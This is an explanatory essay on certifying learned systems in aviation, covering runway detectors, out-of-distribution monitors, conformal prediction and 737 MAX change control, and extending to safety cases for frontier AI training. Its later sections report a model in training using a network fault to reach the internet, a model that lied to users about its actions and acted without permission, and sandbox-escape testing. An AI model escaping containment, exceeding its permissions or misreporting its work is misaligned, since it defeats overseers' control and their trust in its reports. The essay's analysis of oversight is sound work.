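Anticipating a condition helps. Synthetic images nearly tripled the night score, although the comparison does not separate the effect of the night scenes from that of having many more images and airports. But the best detector still scored about 24 points lower at night than by day, even though the developers had anticipated darkness and generated 5,000 images of it. The test was small, and neither this study nor the one by Bougacha and colleagues measured performance in snow.

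### Language models and agents

Conditions of use are even harder to define for large language models and agents, because their users choose both the input and the task. EASA's *Concept Paper* of 2024 left such models for later issues. Even with the wider scope proposed for the third issue, developers would have to decide which parameters describe a conversation. They could list its language, length and subject, but a small change of wording can alter the meaning without changing any of these.

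One proposal is to certify a bounded use of a model instead of the whole model. Suppose an airline uses a language model to assign one of 200 fault codes to each note a mechanic writes. Developers can collect past notes from every aircraft type and workshop, have mechanics label them, and measure the error rate on notes they kept out of development. A conventional program can reject any answer that is not one of the codes. The model's other abilities, such as writing poetry, don't need testing if the application prevents their use.

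The objection is that people and tools change the conditions of use. Mechanics might start typing questions about repairs into the box meant for notes, or the airline might buy a new type of aircraft. If the airline lets the model look up manuals and order parts, the model's errors can have new effects. An agent that uses one of five tools at each of eight steps has 390,625 possible sequences. With three more tools it has nearly 17 million, not counting the different inputs it could give each tool. A tool that reads web pages also makes anything on those pages part of the agent's input, including text that someone wrote to mislead it.

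An airline cannot prevent snow on a runway, but with software it can remove a tool, restrict who uses the system and block every output outside a fixed list. Defining the conditions of use is therefore reasonable where the application itself enforces them. A statement in the manual that the model is only for fault codes would not be enough. Even an enforced list would not catch a wrong code that is on it, so the airline would still need to sample the incoming notes and check the answers. For an agent with open-ended tools, the airline may not be able to say what a representative sample would be.

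### Which views gain

Learning assurance is best supported where inputs are few and measurable, because engineers can define the whole domain and check a model across it. However, the decision diagrams weaken the case for using a network there at all. For cameras, a written ODD is useful even though it is incomplete, because developers can use it to see that they need night images before the detector flies at night. It cannot by itself support approval for a critical function, because detectors can perform very differently on images that fit the same description.

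The results for images therefore support Bloomfield and Rushby's argument for a guard that does not depend on the same image. They also support Downer's more general claim that engineers discover some of the relevant conditions only through use. The FAA's plan to start with functions whose failure has minor effects fits this evidence too, because engineers could then discover a missing parameter without a disaster.

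A blind trial could change this assessment. Developers would publish an ODD and predict the detector's error rate for each part of it. An independent team would then choose real airports, seasons and weather within the ODD, and deliberately vary factors the developers had not listed, such as ploughed taxiways and worn markings. If the predictions held in several such trials, with thousands of approaches in each, that would be good reason to think a written ODD can capture the factors that affect a network's performance. If most errors involved unlisted factors, collecting more data from the same ODD would do little to help.

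## Can a system tell that it is outside its training distribution?

Even if nobody can list every condition in advance, an aircraft might be able to detect an unfamiliar one when it occurs. Out-of-distribution detection methods flag inputs unlike the training data. A monitor of this kind would check each image the runway detector receives and switch to a fallback, such as climbing away, if an image differed too much from the training data.

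### Three events that engineers often confuse

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish between leaving the ODD, leaving the training distribution and being wrong. For the runway detector, each can happen without the other two:

- **Outside the ODD only.** The aircraft is 3.2° off the centre line and the limit is 3°. The developers trained slightly beyond the limit, so the view is familiar and the detector marks the runway correctly.
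- **Outside the training distribution only.** The ODD permits wet runways, but the developers happened to collect images of dry ones. The detector marks its first wet runway correctly anyway.
- **Wrong only.** On a clear day, within every limit and in a scene much like thousands of training images, the detector marks the taxiway.

Each event needs its own monitor. To detect when the aircraft leaves the ODD, a conventional program can compare its position with the ODD's limits, and engineers can verify the program in the usual way. To detect a shift, a monitor has to compare the image with the training images. To predict an error, it has to examine what the network does with the image. Only errors cause harm directly, so the first two monitors are useful to the extent that errors happen mostly outside the ODD or the training distribution.

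Dario and colleagues tested this with a small runway detector, trained on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested on 2,212 images of 79 others. They counted an answer as wrong unless the predicted box and the true one overlapped by at least 70%. By that strict standard, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of the test images. Of the three monitors, one checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the ODD. Another compared four simple image properties, including brightness and saturation, with their range in training. The third checked whether the network's internal values resembled those it had produced when it was right.

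Together, the monitors caught 48% of the errors, but they also rejected 39% of the images that the detector got right. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught 41% of the errors. Among the images the monitors accepted, the error rate was 17.7%. The ODD monitor alone was hardly better than chance, since it rejected 20.5% of images and caught 23% of errors. The internal monitor was more selective, catching 20% of errors while rejecting less than 11% of images. The researchers chose simple monitors to illustrate the three types, so better ones may exist. In this test, though, leaving the ODD or the training distribution was a poor sign that the detector was wrong.

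### Confidence, distance and disagreement

Most methods give each image x a score S(x) and accept the image if its score is at least a threshold τ. *MM++* (2026) writes this rule as S(x) ≥ τ. Developers set τ using familiar images, for example so that 95% of them pass.

The simplest score is the network's own confidence. The network produces a raw number zₖ for each possible answer k and converts these numbers into shares that add up to one:

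pₖ = e^(zₖ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …).

The monitor uses the largest share as its confidence. If the raw numbers are 4 for "runway" and 0 for "no runway", the confidence is 98%. A frozen river that produced the same two numbers would also get 98%.

Confidence is most useful when it is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence, for example, are correct 90% of the time. Developers can check this only for conditions they have data on. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a network that locates the runway's corners and estimates the uncertainty of each position. On ordinary images, its uncertainty estimates were well calibrated but slightly overconfident. The system also checks whether the corners are consistent with one another, an idea borrowed from how GPS receivers look for faulty satellites. This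 check becomes less reliable as the errors at different corners become more correlated, which could happen if snow hid a whole side of the runway.

A second method measures distance inside the network. On the way to an answer, the network turns an image into a list of numbers called features, h(x). If μ is the average of these lists over the training images and Σ describes how the features vary together, the Mahalanobis distance is

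d(x) = √((h(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ)).

With a single feature, the distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. If the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, a value of 18 is 4 standard deviations away. However, features contain only what the network has learned to use. If it has learned to ignore what surrounds a dark strip, a ploughed taxiway may have the same features as a familiar runway.

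Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither score measures unfamiliarity. A network can be unsure about a familiar kind of scene, such as a runway in heavy glare, and sure about a new one. An image from the training distribution can also have unusual features. Larger models, more data and combinations of the two scores did not solve this problem.

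Developers can also train several networks from different starting points and measure how much they disagree. If M networks give probabilities p₁ to p_M with average p̄, the variance is

((p₁ − p̄)² + … + (p_M − p̄)²) / M.

Suppose five networks estimate the probability that an image shows a runway as 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. The average is 0.6 and the variance is 0.108, which is large for numbers between zero and one. The networks' outputs tend to be similar where the training images tightly constrain the answer and to differ elsewhere. Running five networks takes about five times as much computing as running one, which is a heavy load for a flight computer, and all five may make the same mistake if they were trained on the same images.

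### Conformal prediction and its one assumption

Conformal prediction makes the answer less precise until it is right often enough. The team takes n images that it did not use in training and records how far the detector missed on each, giving scores s₁ to sₙ. It chooses an acceptable miss rate α and finds q, the score in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ when the scores are in order from smallest to largest (the brackets mean rounding up). For a new image,

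P(sₙ₊₁ ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α.

If the new score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores, its chance of being among the k smallest is at least k/(n + 1). With 999 images and α = 0.05, q is the 950th smallest score. If q is 12 pixels, moving the marked edge out by 12 pixels will be enough at least 95% of the time. The guarantee does not depend on how the network works.

Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, enlarged the boxes that two detectors drew around runways. Any of a box's four sides can be wrong, so they allowed each side a quarter of the total miss rate. They aimed for 70% of boxes to contain the whole runway, and 73.9% to 77.1% did. The boxes had to grow by only about 11% to 16% in width and height.

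Aviation needs much more than 70%, and stricter targets require more data. The position in the ordering cannot exceed n, the number of images, so a miss rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999 images, or about four million to cover all four sides of a box. With fewer images, the method can meet the target only by returning the entire picture.

The guarantee is also an average. *Multi-Agent Reachability Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (2023), which uses conformal prediction to warn a landing aircraft about vehicles on the runway, notes that the method cannot give an interval conditional on a particular input. A detector could be right on 97% of clear approaches and 57% of snowy ones, and still meet a 95% target if 5% of approaches were snowy.

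All this assumes exchangeability, which means that the old and new scores are equally likely to come in any order. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) relies on this assumption to decide when to issue a safety alert at a chosen miss rate. Distribution shift breaks the assumption. If the team collected its 999 images in summer, snowy images would tend to have the largest scores, and 12 pixels might be too few for nearly all of them.

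Adaptive versions drop the assumption and correct themselves over time. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a simple rule in 2021. Let eₜ be 1 if answer t was a miss and 0 if it was not. The method then uses a new error level for the next answer:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − eₜ).

With a target α of 0.05 and a step size γ of 0.01, each miss lowers the level by 0.0095, which widens the next margin, and each success raises it by 0.0005. Five misses in a row would lower it from 5% to 0.25%. However the weather changes, the average miss rate over 10,000 answers will be within about one percentage point of the target. But the aircraft needs feedback soon after each answer on whether it was right, and the rule widens the margin only after a miss, so it suits a forecast that crews can check every few minutes better than a landing.

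### Why no method works for every shift

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether any method could learn to recognise all kinds of unfamiliar data from familiar data alone. They called the problem learnable if, as the training set grows, some method's expected error approaches the lowest that its family of rules allows, whatever the familiar and unfamiliar distributions are.

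If the two distributions may overlap, the problem is not learnable by any family of rules that can draw the line between familiar and unfamiliar in more than one way. Suppose an image of a hazy runway could come from either distribution. The best rule depends on whether most hazy images in service will be familiar or unfamiliar, but the training images are the same in both cases.

Ruling out overlap does not solve the problem. Fang and colleagues proved that it remains unlearnable under three conditions:

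1. For every possible input, at least one rule in the family would flag it.
2. The family has limited flexibility, in the technical sense of a finite VC dimension.
3. There is no upper limit on how many different inputs a rule can accept as familiar.

Families of neural networks often meet these conditions when there are infinitely many possible inputs. The number of possible digital images is finite, which formally breaks the third condition, but it is too large for that to help in practice. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar results for a measure that does not depend on a threshold, so choosing a better τ does not avoid the problem.

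A monitor may still work on snow despite these theorems. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) showed that OOD detection becomes learnable if unfamiliar inputs always lie more than a fixed distance from familiar ones. The monitor can then accept any input within that distance of a training example and flag the rest. They also showed that without such a gap, keeping familiar and unfamiliar inputs from overlapping does not guarantee learnability, even when the monitor can use any rule. A snow-covered runway may be far from every training image, but a ploughed taxiway is dangerous because it resembles something in the training data.

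### Large shifts and subtle ones

Experiments show that methods for detecting unfamiliar images with an already trained classifier are now highly effective when the images are very different from the training data but less effective when they are similar to it, according to *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026). Similar images activate the network's features in much the same way as familiar ones do.

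Researchers often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, then measure how many unfamiliar ones also pass. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) did this for 21 methods on a new set of difficult photographs. With the best combination of method and network, 64.4% of the unfamiliar images passed. On 11 popular test sets, the average pass rate for unfamiliar images fell from 22.6% to 12.2% after the researchers cleaned the data.

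The runway experiment by Dario and colleagues also included artificially degraded images. The table shows how the monitor of simple image properties and the monitor of internal values performed. Each pair of percentages gives the share of errors caught, then the share of correct answers rejected.

| Images | Detector wrong | Image properties | Internal values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 20% | 20% / 19% | 20% / 8% |
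| Light fog | 24% | 37% / 41% | 21% / 10% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 39% | 16% / 22% | 16% / 18% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

The first monitor flagged heavy fog and rejected nearly all of those images, although the detector was still right on 71% of them. It mostly missed the medium blur, which nearly doubled the detector's error rate without changing brightness or saturation enough to stand out. A monitor that relies on a network's own processing can fail along with the network. The internal monitor caught only 6% of the errors under heavy noise, the condition in which both it and the detector did worst.

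The best detection method also changes with the domain, according to *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026), so a manufacturer could not choose one by its score on everyday photographs. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), methods separated unfamiliar from familiar images well, but the scores for different kinds of unfamiliar image overlapped heavily. A crew could not tell from such a score whether the problem was snow or a dirty lens.

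### A million landings with a monitor

The earlier example had 1,000 unfamiliar landings in every million, with about 10 failures among them and one among the rest. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of the unfamiliar landings and falsely flags 1% of the ordinary ones. It raises 950 true alarms and 9,990 false ones. If the fallback is always safe, about 0.5 failures remain in unfamiliar conditions and one in ordinary conditions.

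| Monitor | Alarms per million landings | True alarms | Failures per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Catches 95%, falsely flags 1% | 10,940 | 950 (8.7%) | 1.5 |
| Catches 50%, falsely flags 1% | 10,490 | 500 (4.8%) | 6.0 |
| Catches 36%, falsely flags 5% | 50,310 | 360 (0.7%) | 7.3 |

The last row uses the best result on the difficult photographs. It is only an illustration, because real snow might be easier to recognise than those images, or a ploughed taxiway might be harder.

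The calculation assumes that the landings the monitor misses are no more dangerous than those it catches. They may well be more dangerous, since an image that the monitor wrongly classes as familiar may also cause the detector to make an error. If half of the ten failures happened in the 5% of unfamiliar landings that the monitor missed, about six failures per million would remain, the same as with a monitor that catches only 50% of unfamiliar landings. Manufacturers should therefore measure the share of failures a monitor prevents, as well as the share of unfamiliar images it flags.

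The fallback must also be very safe, because the aircraft would use it often. The better monitor prevents 9.5 failures but triggers 10,940 fallbacks. If more than about one fallback in 1,150 led to an accident, the aircraft would be safer without the monitor. With 50% detection, the limit is about one in 2,100.

Benchmarks usually measure a monitor's errors per image, but what matters to crews is how many landings set off a false alarm. A camera that takes ten images a second collects 600 in the last minute of an approach. If each image had a 1% chance of being falsely flagged, independently of the others, 99.8% of ordinary landings would trigger at least one alarm. Designers can require several flags in a row, but this helps less than it would if errors were independent, because successive images are so alike that one false flag makes another more likely.

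### When crews stop believing the alarm

A pilot who made 200 automatic landings a year with the better monitor would get about two alarms a year, but a true one only about every five years. Even the true alarms would seldom matter, because the detector fails on only one unfamiliar landing in 100. A crew that ignored an alarm would land safely about 1,149 times out of 1,150, so crews would learn to distrust a monitor that was working as designed.

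If crews acted on only half of the alarms, about 6.2 failures per million would remain. A monitor that catches 95% of unfamiliar landings would then prevent slightly fewer failures than one that catches 50% but whose alarms crews always act on.

Airlines' pooled data showed that pilots became less inclined to heed terrain warnings when too many seemed needless. People may also restrict or switch off a warning system. On Guam, the FAA had restricted a system that alerts controllers to low-flying aircraft, in order to reduce nuisance alarms. In 1997, a Korean Air jet hit a hill while approaching the island, and the NTSB listed the FAA's decision among the contributing factors.

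Engineers would find it harder to reduce needless alarms here than they did with terrain warnings, because the monitor's unfamiliarity score does not distinguish one kind of shift from another. They could still look for patterns in the recorded weather and airports. The monitor also could not wait until the last instant, as the F-16's ground-collision system does, because its score does not measure how much time is left.

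If the switch to the fallback were automatic, the crew's doubts would no longer matter, but the airline would still have to accept about 110 fallbacks a day across 10,000 landings, about 100 of them unnecessary.

### Evidence a regulator could accept

The theory rules out a claim that a monitor detects whatever is unfamiliar. A regulator could accept a narrower claim, for example that the monitor flags snow-covered runways, fog above a stated density and a dirty lens, each at a stated rate. If the monitor flagged all 59 of 59 independent landings in one of these conditions, the manufacturer could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of such landings.

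The test conditions must be new to both the network and the monitor. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) warns that some tests label a category "unfamiliar" although the network trained on it, so the score may reflect this contamination instead of the monitor's quality. For runways, the developers should withhold all snowy images from training. Bougacha and colleagues use a similar design, training a detector on all but one of their image sources. An independent team could add conditions that it does not reveal beforehand, which would give some indication of how the monitor performs in unexpected conditions.

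Manufacturers could measure false alarms by running the monitor in service without letting it act. A month at 10,000 landings a day would give a precise rate for that season and those airports. Unfamiliar landings that the monitor misses are harder to count, because someone would have to look for them in a random sample of the landings without an alarm. If the monitor catches 95% of unfamiliar landings, about one in 20,000 of the landings without an alarm is unfamiliar, so a sample would need about 200,000 landings to contain ten.

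A monitor that met all these tests would still deserve only limited credit. Catching 95% of failures in unfamiliar conditions makes them 20 times rarer, which is valuable when the detector advises a pilot. For automatic landing, 1.5 failures per million landings is still more than a thousand times the ceiling of one in a billion flight hours, if a flight lasts about an hour and each failure is catastrophic. The aircraft would therefore still need another safeguard, though the monitor could reduce how often it depends on it.

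## Can approval survive changes to the model?

If a monitor or a pilot's report shows that the runway detector fails in snow, its developers will want to retrain it on snowy images. Retraining produces a different network from the one the regulator approved. How much of the old approval still applies depends on whether engineers can work out what changed.

### One approval for one configuration

The FAA approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. The manufacturer keeps records that identify the design exactly, including the version of every program on board, and needs further approval to change the design. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, as described in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), engineers must assess the areas they changed and any areas the change affects, but they don't have to reassess the rest. The report is by the Joint Authorities Technical Review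 (JATR), a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators that examined how the FAA had certified the 737 MAX's flight controls.

Traceability makes partial reassessment possible for conventional software. Suppose the landing-gear warning should sound at 800 feet instead of 500. In a change-impact analysis, engineers follow the links from that requirement to the code that compares heights and to the tests for that code. They also look for other functions that use the same value. They then rerun the affected tests, without retesting unrelated functions such as the fuel gauges, and record the program as a new version.

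After delivery, the manufacturer monitors the fleet. If an unsafe condition appears, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, which requires an inspection, a repair or a new procedure for every aircraft of the type. A directive could ban use of the runway detector on snow-covered runways within days, long before a retrained version was ready.

### How the 737 MAX outgrew its safety assessment

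The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017 as the fourth generation of a design it had first certified in 1967. One new function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), could lower the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, then modified it to stop the nose from rising too much at low speed.

That modification let MCAS move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees in ten seconds, up from 0.6 degrees in the first version, according to AVweb's *Boeing Made MAX MCAS More Aggressive In Late Development*. The redesign also left MCAS relying mainly on a single sensor for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. AVweb's *FAA Oversight Of MAX MCAS Changes Questioned* adds that Boeing increased the movement after the FAA's initial review, and that the agency reportedly did not vet the change thoroughly.

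JATR found that Boeing did not consistently update its certification documents, including its hazard and safety assessments, as MCAS changed, and that nobody identified how the changes might add to the crew's workload. It also found that Boeing had reused data and assumptions from an earlier aircraft without checking closely enough that they suited the new one.

According to the review quoted in Bellamy (2019), one assumption was that a pilot would respond to a false MCAS activation within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so the expected movement was only 4 × 0.27 ≈ 1.1 degrees. The reviewers could find no studies to support the guidance on reaction times. If a pilot took eight seconds, the stabiliser would move about 2.2 degrees. The first version of MCAS could have moved it by at most 0.6 degrees in that time. Raising that limit therefore made safety depend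 much more on the pilot's reaction time, even though the assumed reaction time had not changed.

The two fatal crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, followed false readings from the sensor. In its review, the FAA (2022) listed three safety issues with MCAS: its use of a single sensor, its repeated commands and how far it could move the stabiliser.

Poor record-keeping was part of the problem, but so was the Changed Product Rule. JATR concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, which worked well for separate changes but did not deal adequately with their cumulative effects or with interactions between systems. The sensors were the same as on the previous model and MCAS did not affect them, so they counted as neither a change nor an area affected by one, even though they could affect MCAS. JATR recommended that engineers also examine "areas affecting a change".

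The mandatory fix also fell short. Nine days after the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that added a procedure for crews to the flight manual but left the software unchanged. The second crash came four months later, and the FAA grounded the aircraft three days after that. A directive can reach a whole fleet quickly, but it helps only if the people who write it understand the fault well enough.

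### What changes when a network is retrained

Suppose the old runway detector gets 300 of 10,000 test images wrong. The retrained version corrects 120 of those errors but makes 40 new ones.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 9,660 | 40 |
| **Old version wrong** | 120 | 180 |

The error rate has fallen from 3% to 2.2%, and a split of 120 corrected errors to 40 new ones is far too uneven to be luck, so the new version is better on average. But the 40 regressions, cases that the old version got right, could be anywhere in the operational design domain. If all 40 were among 400 images of wet runways in low sun, and the new version corrected none of the old errors there, the error rate in those conditions would have risen by ten percentage points.

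Engineers cannot use a change-impact analysis to narrow down what to recheck after retraining a network. Retraining can alter every weight, and no requirement links particular weights to conditions such as wet runways, so in principle the change can affect every output.

Retraining the network may also stop unchanged parts of the system from working properly. A monitor that compares the network's internal values with those from training needs new reference values, because the retrained network represents images differently. A 12-pixel safety margin calculated from the old network's errors may be too small for the new one.

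Engineers can compare the two versions by giving them the same images. Suppose the old version has guided three million landings without a failure and the airline has kept the images. The manufacturer can run the new version on all of them and have people examine the landings where the two versions disagree. If they find no dangerous error, and the old version's answers were acceptable wherever the two agree, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that the new version's failure rate is also below about one in a million in conditions like these.

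This would save years of flying, but the developers must keep those landings out of the training data, where they would also be useful. Replay is also less reliable if the detector steers the aircraft, because a different output early in the approach would have changed the aircraft's path and so the images the camera recorded.

### Four ways to approve a changing model

The most cautious answer is to freeze each version and approve it separately. The UK Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) recommends fixed models for early applications. The FAA takes the same approach to learned models, but notes that the work of assuring each revision limits how often manufacturers can issue one. It wants assurance methods proportional to the revision, but the size of a revision is hard to judge for a neural network. Adding 500 images to a detector's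 training data could change its output for any scene, so engineers would have to repeat most of the tests. If that took six months, a known fault would stay in service that long unless a directive restricted the detector's use.

US medical regulation offers a way to avoid some of that delay. Since 2022, the law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan.

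A plan for the runway detector might allow retraining on images from new airports within the existing operational design domain, with the same camera and network design. Its value would depend heavily on the test each update had to pass. The update that broke 40 cases would pass a test of average error. But if the new errors were concentrated on wet runways in low sun, it would fail a rule that no condition may get worse by more than half a percentage point. The plan should also compare each version with the one the regulator originally approved. If each version could be half a point worse than the last, ten updates could add up to a five-point decline, the kind of cumulative effect that the Changed Product Rule handled badly. Even with both checks, a plan cannot protect against regressions in conditions that nobody listed.

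Releasing the model in stages could expose some of those regressions and limit how often they recur before engineers withdraw the update. Suppose an update introduces an error that occurs once in 10,000 approaches, and the fleet makes 10,000 approaches a day. If every aircraft has the update, the error will occur about once a day. If only 1% have it, the first error will take about 100 days to appear on average. If engineers then need 30 days to diagnose the fault and withdraw the update, the full fleet will make about 30 more errors, while the small group will probably make none.

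A manufacturer could learn faster by running the new version in the background on every aircraft while the old one stayed in use. This needs spare computing power, and a summer trial would not test the new version in snow.

OpenAI releases its general-purpose models in stages. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. It also stages training. In August 2026, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was holding back its largest planned run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones about the model's behaviour and the safeguards.

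OpenAI also used replay before redeploying a model that had taken unwanted actions during internal use. It recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had taken those actions, this time with new monitoring in place. The monitoring caught considerably more of the actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be low in severity. This is good evidence that the safeguards would work if the known problems recurred, but weak evidence about problems that had not yet appeared.

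The fourth possibility is to assure the learning process, so that the model can keep changing in service without separate approval for each version. The FAA regards this as a research topic and gives it lower priority than learned models. In 2024, it expected the work to remain at an early stage for more than three years. It thought new regulations might be needed, for example to require active monitoring or recurrent certification. The Military Aviation Authority also expects adaptive systems to bring "significant certification challenges". It suggests that a military drone that uses such a system for a safety-related function may need a safety net, a manual override or a kill switch.

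The difficulty depends on how much the system can change. If a camera adjusts a single brightness setting with 100 possible values, engineers can treat the setting as another input and test the detector at every value before approval. They cannot test every combination of values for a network that may change 100,000 weights. An engineer might prove that each update reduces the error on recent images, but if those images all came from dry runways, the network could still get worse on wet ones.

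The study of reinforcement learning that EUROCAE plans for June 2027 will only identify gaps in the draft standard, so a method of compliance would have to come later. A manufacturer could also use reinforcement learning to train a model in a simulator, freeze the model before it enters service, and have it approved like any other learned model.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, change much faster than aircraft. Less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI cancelled the release of its planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the new model had regressed in two areas. It was more often dishonest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and more inclined to go ahead with tasks without permission, sometimes using outside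 tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI caught these regressions because it had tests for both behaviours.

The same month, OpenAI proposed a stricter condition for training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

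A released model is usually frozen until the next version, but a model in training is a learning system in the FAA's sense. Its weights keep changing while it runs programs and uses tools, and its mistakes can affect the outside world. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on 20 September a model in training exploited a faulty network setting to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. A safety case for a training run therefore has to cover versions of the model that don't exist yet, which is the problem the FAA has left to research.

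OpenAI's guidelines address this by combining training against misbehaviour with containment and live monitoring. 卜 describes the review process in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A second team member looks for weaknesses in the case for a training run and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Auditors must have enough access to check that the case is valid.

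A safety case expires when one of its premises stops being true or loses its supporting evidence. At least five kinds of event could cause this for a frontier model.

| Event | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|
| Training makes the model more capable | The containment tests used a weaker model |
| The model gets new users, tools or network access | The argument was about a different context |
| Someone finds a security hole or a new kind of misbehaviour | A premise was false or incomplete |
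| The model reveals less of its reasoning | The monitor may catch fewer problems than it did in tests |
| A model that supplied training data turns out to be misaligned | The data may have passed the fault to the new model |

OpenAI has provided for parts of this list. It reportedly wants a plan for immediately pausing all related runs if a new issue, such as a security vulnerability, might invalidate the case. The stage reviews cover wider access. OpenAI also measures how reliably monitors can detect mistakes from a model's reasoning and actions, during training and before deployment.

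For the last kind of event, the guidelines require something like aviation's configuration records, which let an airline find every aircraft that contains a faulty part. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, developers should be able to identify every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading another model's answers, and remove its effects if necessary. Removing these effects is harder than removing a faulty part, because a model trained on the misaligned model's data may have to be retrained from an earlier version.

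Growing capability is the hardest event to handle, because it happens continuously. A sandbox, the isolated environment in which a model runs, can stay exactly as engineers approved it while the model inside becomes better at escaping. Like the 737's sensor, the sandbox is unchanged, but the safety of the changed part depends on it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the company recommends repeatedly attacking its sandboxes with checkpoints, saved versions of the model from the same training run. Each test supports the case only until the model becomes substantially more capable than the checkpoint.

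Developers need a way to recognise when that has happened. OpenAI later proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold, as reported in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). It would base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and on other evaluations. But OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at attacking a sandbox without crossing a threshold based on perplexity alone.

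A safer rule would let the case lapse after a fixed amount of training, or on a fixed date, unless reviewers renewed it. The developers of MCAS could increase its power fourfold without anyone redoing the whole safety assessment, partly because someone first had to recognise that the change was important enough to require it. With automatic expiry, the developer would have to show that the old argument still held before continuing training. Frequent renewals would be expensive, and reviewers might start approving them as a formality.

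The reviewers' independence would matter too. JATR did not object to the FAA letting Boeing employees make many certification decisions on its behalf, provided the agency stayed sufficiently involved. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently, and those employees reportedly faced undue pressure. At OpenAI, the leaders who can veto a training run work for the company that wants the finished model, and rivals may release their own models while a run is paused. To check whether a case had expired, auditors would need to know about every significant change to the model, its tools and its safeguards.

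## Can people take over when the system fails?

Several of the uses described so far, such as the cruise-level adviser, have a low criticality grade because a pilot can step in. A safety analysis may rely on the crew only if they would recognise the warning, and a learned model may not give one. If the runway detector marks a taxiway as a runway with high confidence, nothing warns the crew, and the snow that caused the error may also keep the pilot from seeing the runway.

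Take the detector that makes 11 errors in a million landings, ten of them in unfamiliar conditions. If pilots catch 99% of its errors in familiar conditions but only half of those in unfamiliar conditions, they would miss about five errors per million landings. An analyst who applied the 99% figure to all 11 errors would expect them to miss 0.11, which is about 45 times too low.

### What airlines learned about crews and automation

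In December 1978, United Airlines Flight 173 circled near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. The other crew members had been watching the fuel but did not get the captain to understand how little was left. After this and similar accidents, airlines began to teach crew resource management (CRM), which covers sharing tasks, speaking up and checking one another's work. EASA quotes a definition of CRM as the effective use of all available resources, including equipment and procedures as well as people.

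Crews also have to know what the automation is doing and what it will do next, which specialists call mode awareness. In 1992, an Air Inter Airbus hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. The most likely explanation is that the pilots meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode that treated their entry as 3,300 feet per minute, roughly four times the descent rate they intended.

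Airline pilots regularly return to a simulator to practise emergencies, but practice helps less when the emergency comes as a surprise. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator in 2013. The pilots responded well to a stall or an engine failure presented as in training, but more slowly and less consistently when it came unexpectedly. In a second study, of 16 pilots, the pilots' hand-flying skills had remained fairly good. They had more trouble recognising instrument failures and keeping track of their position without a map display. A pilot who takes over from automation may need to do both.

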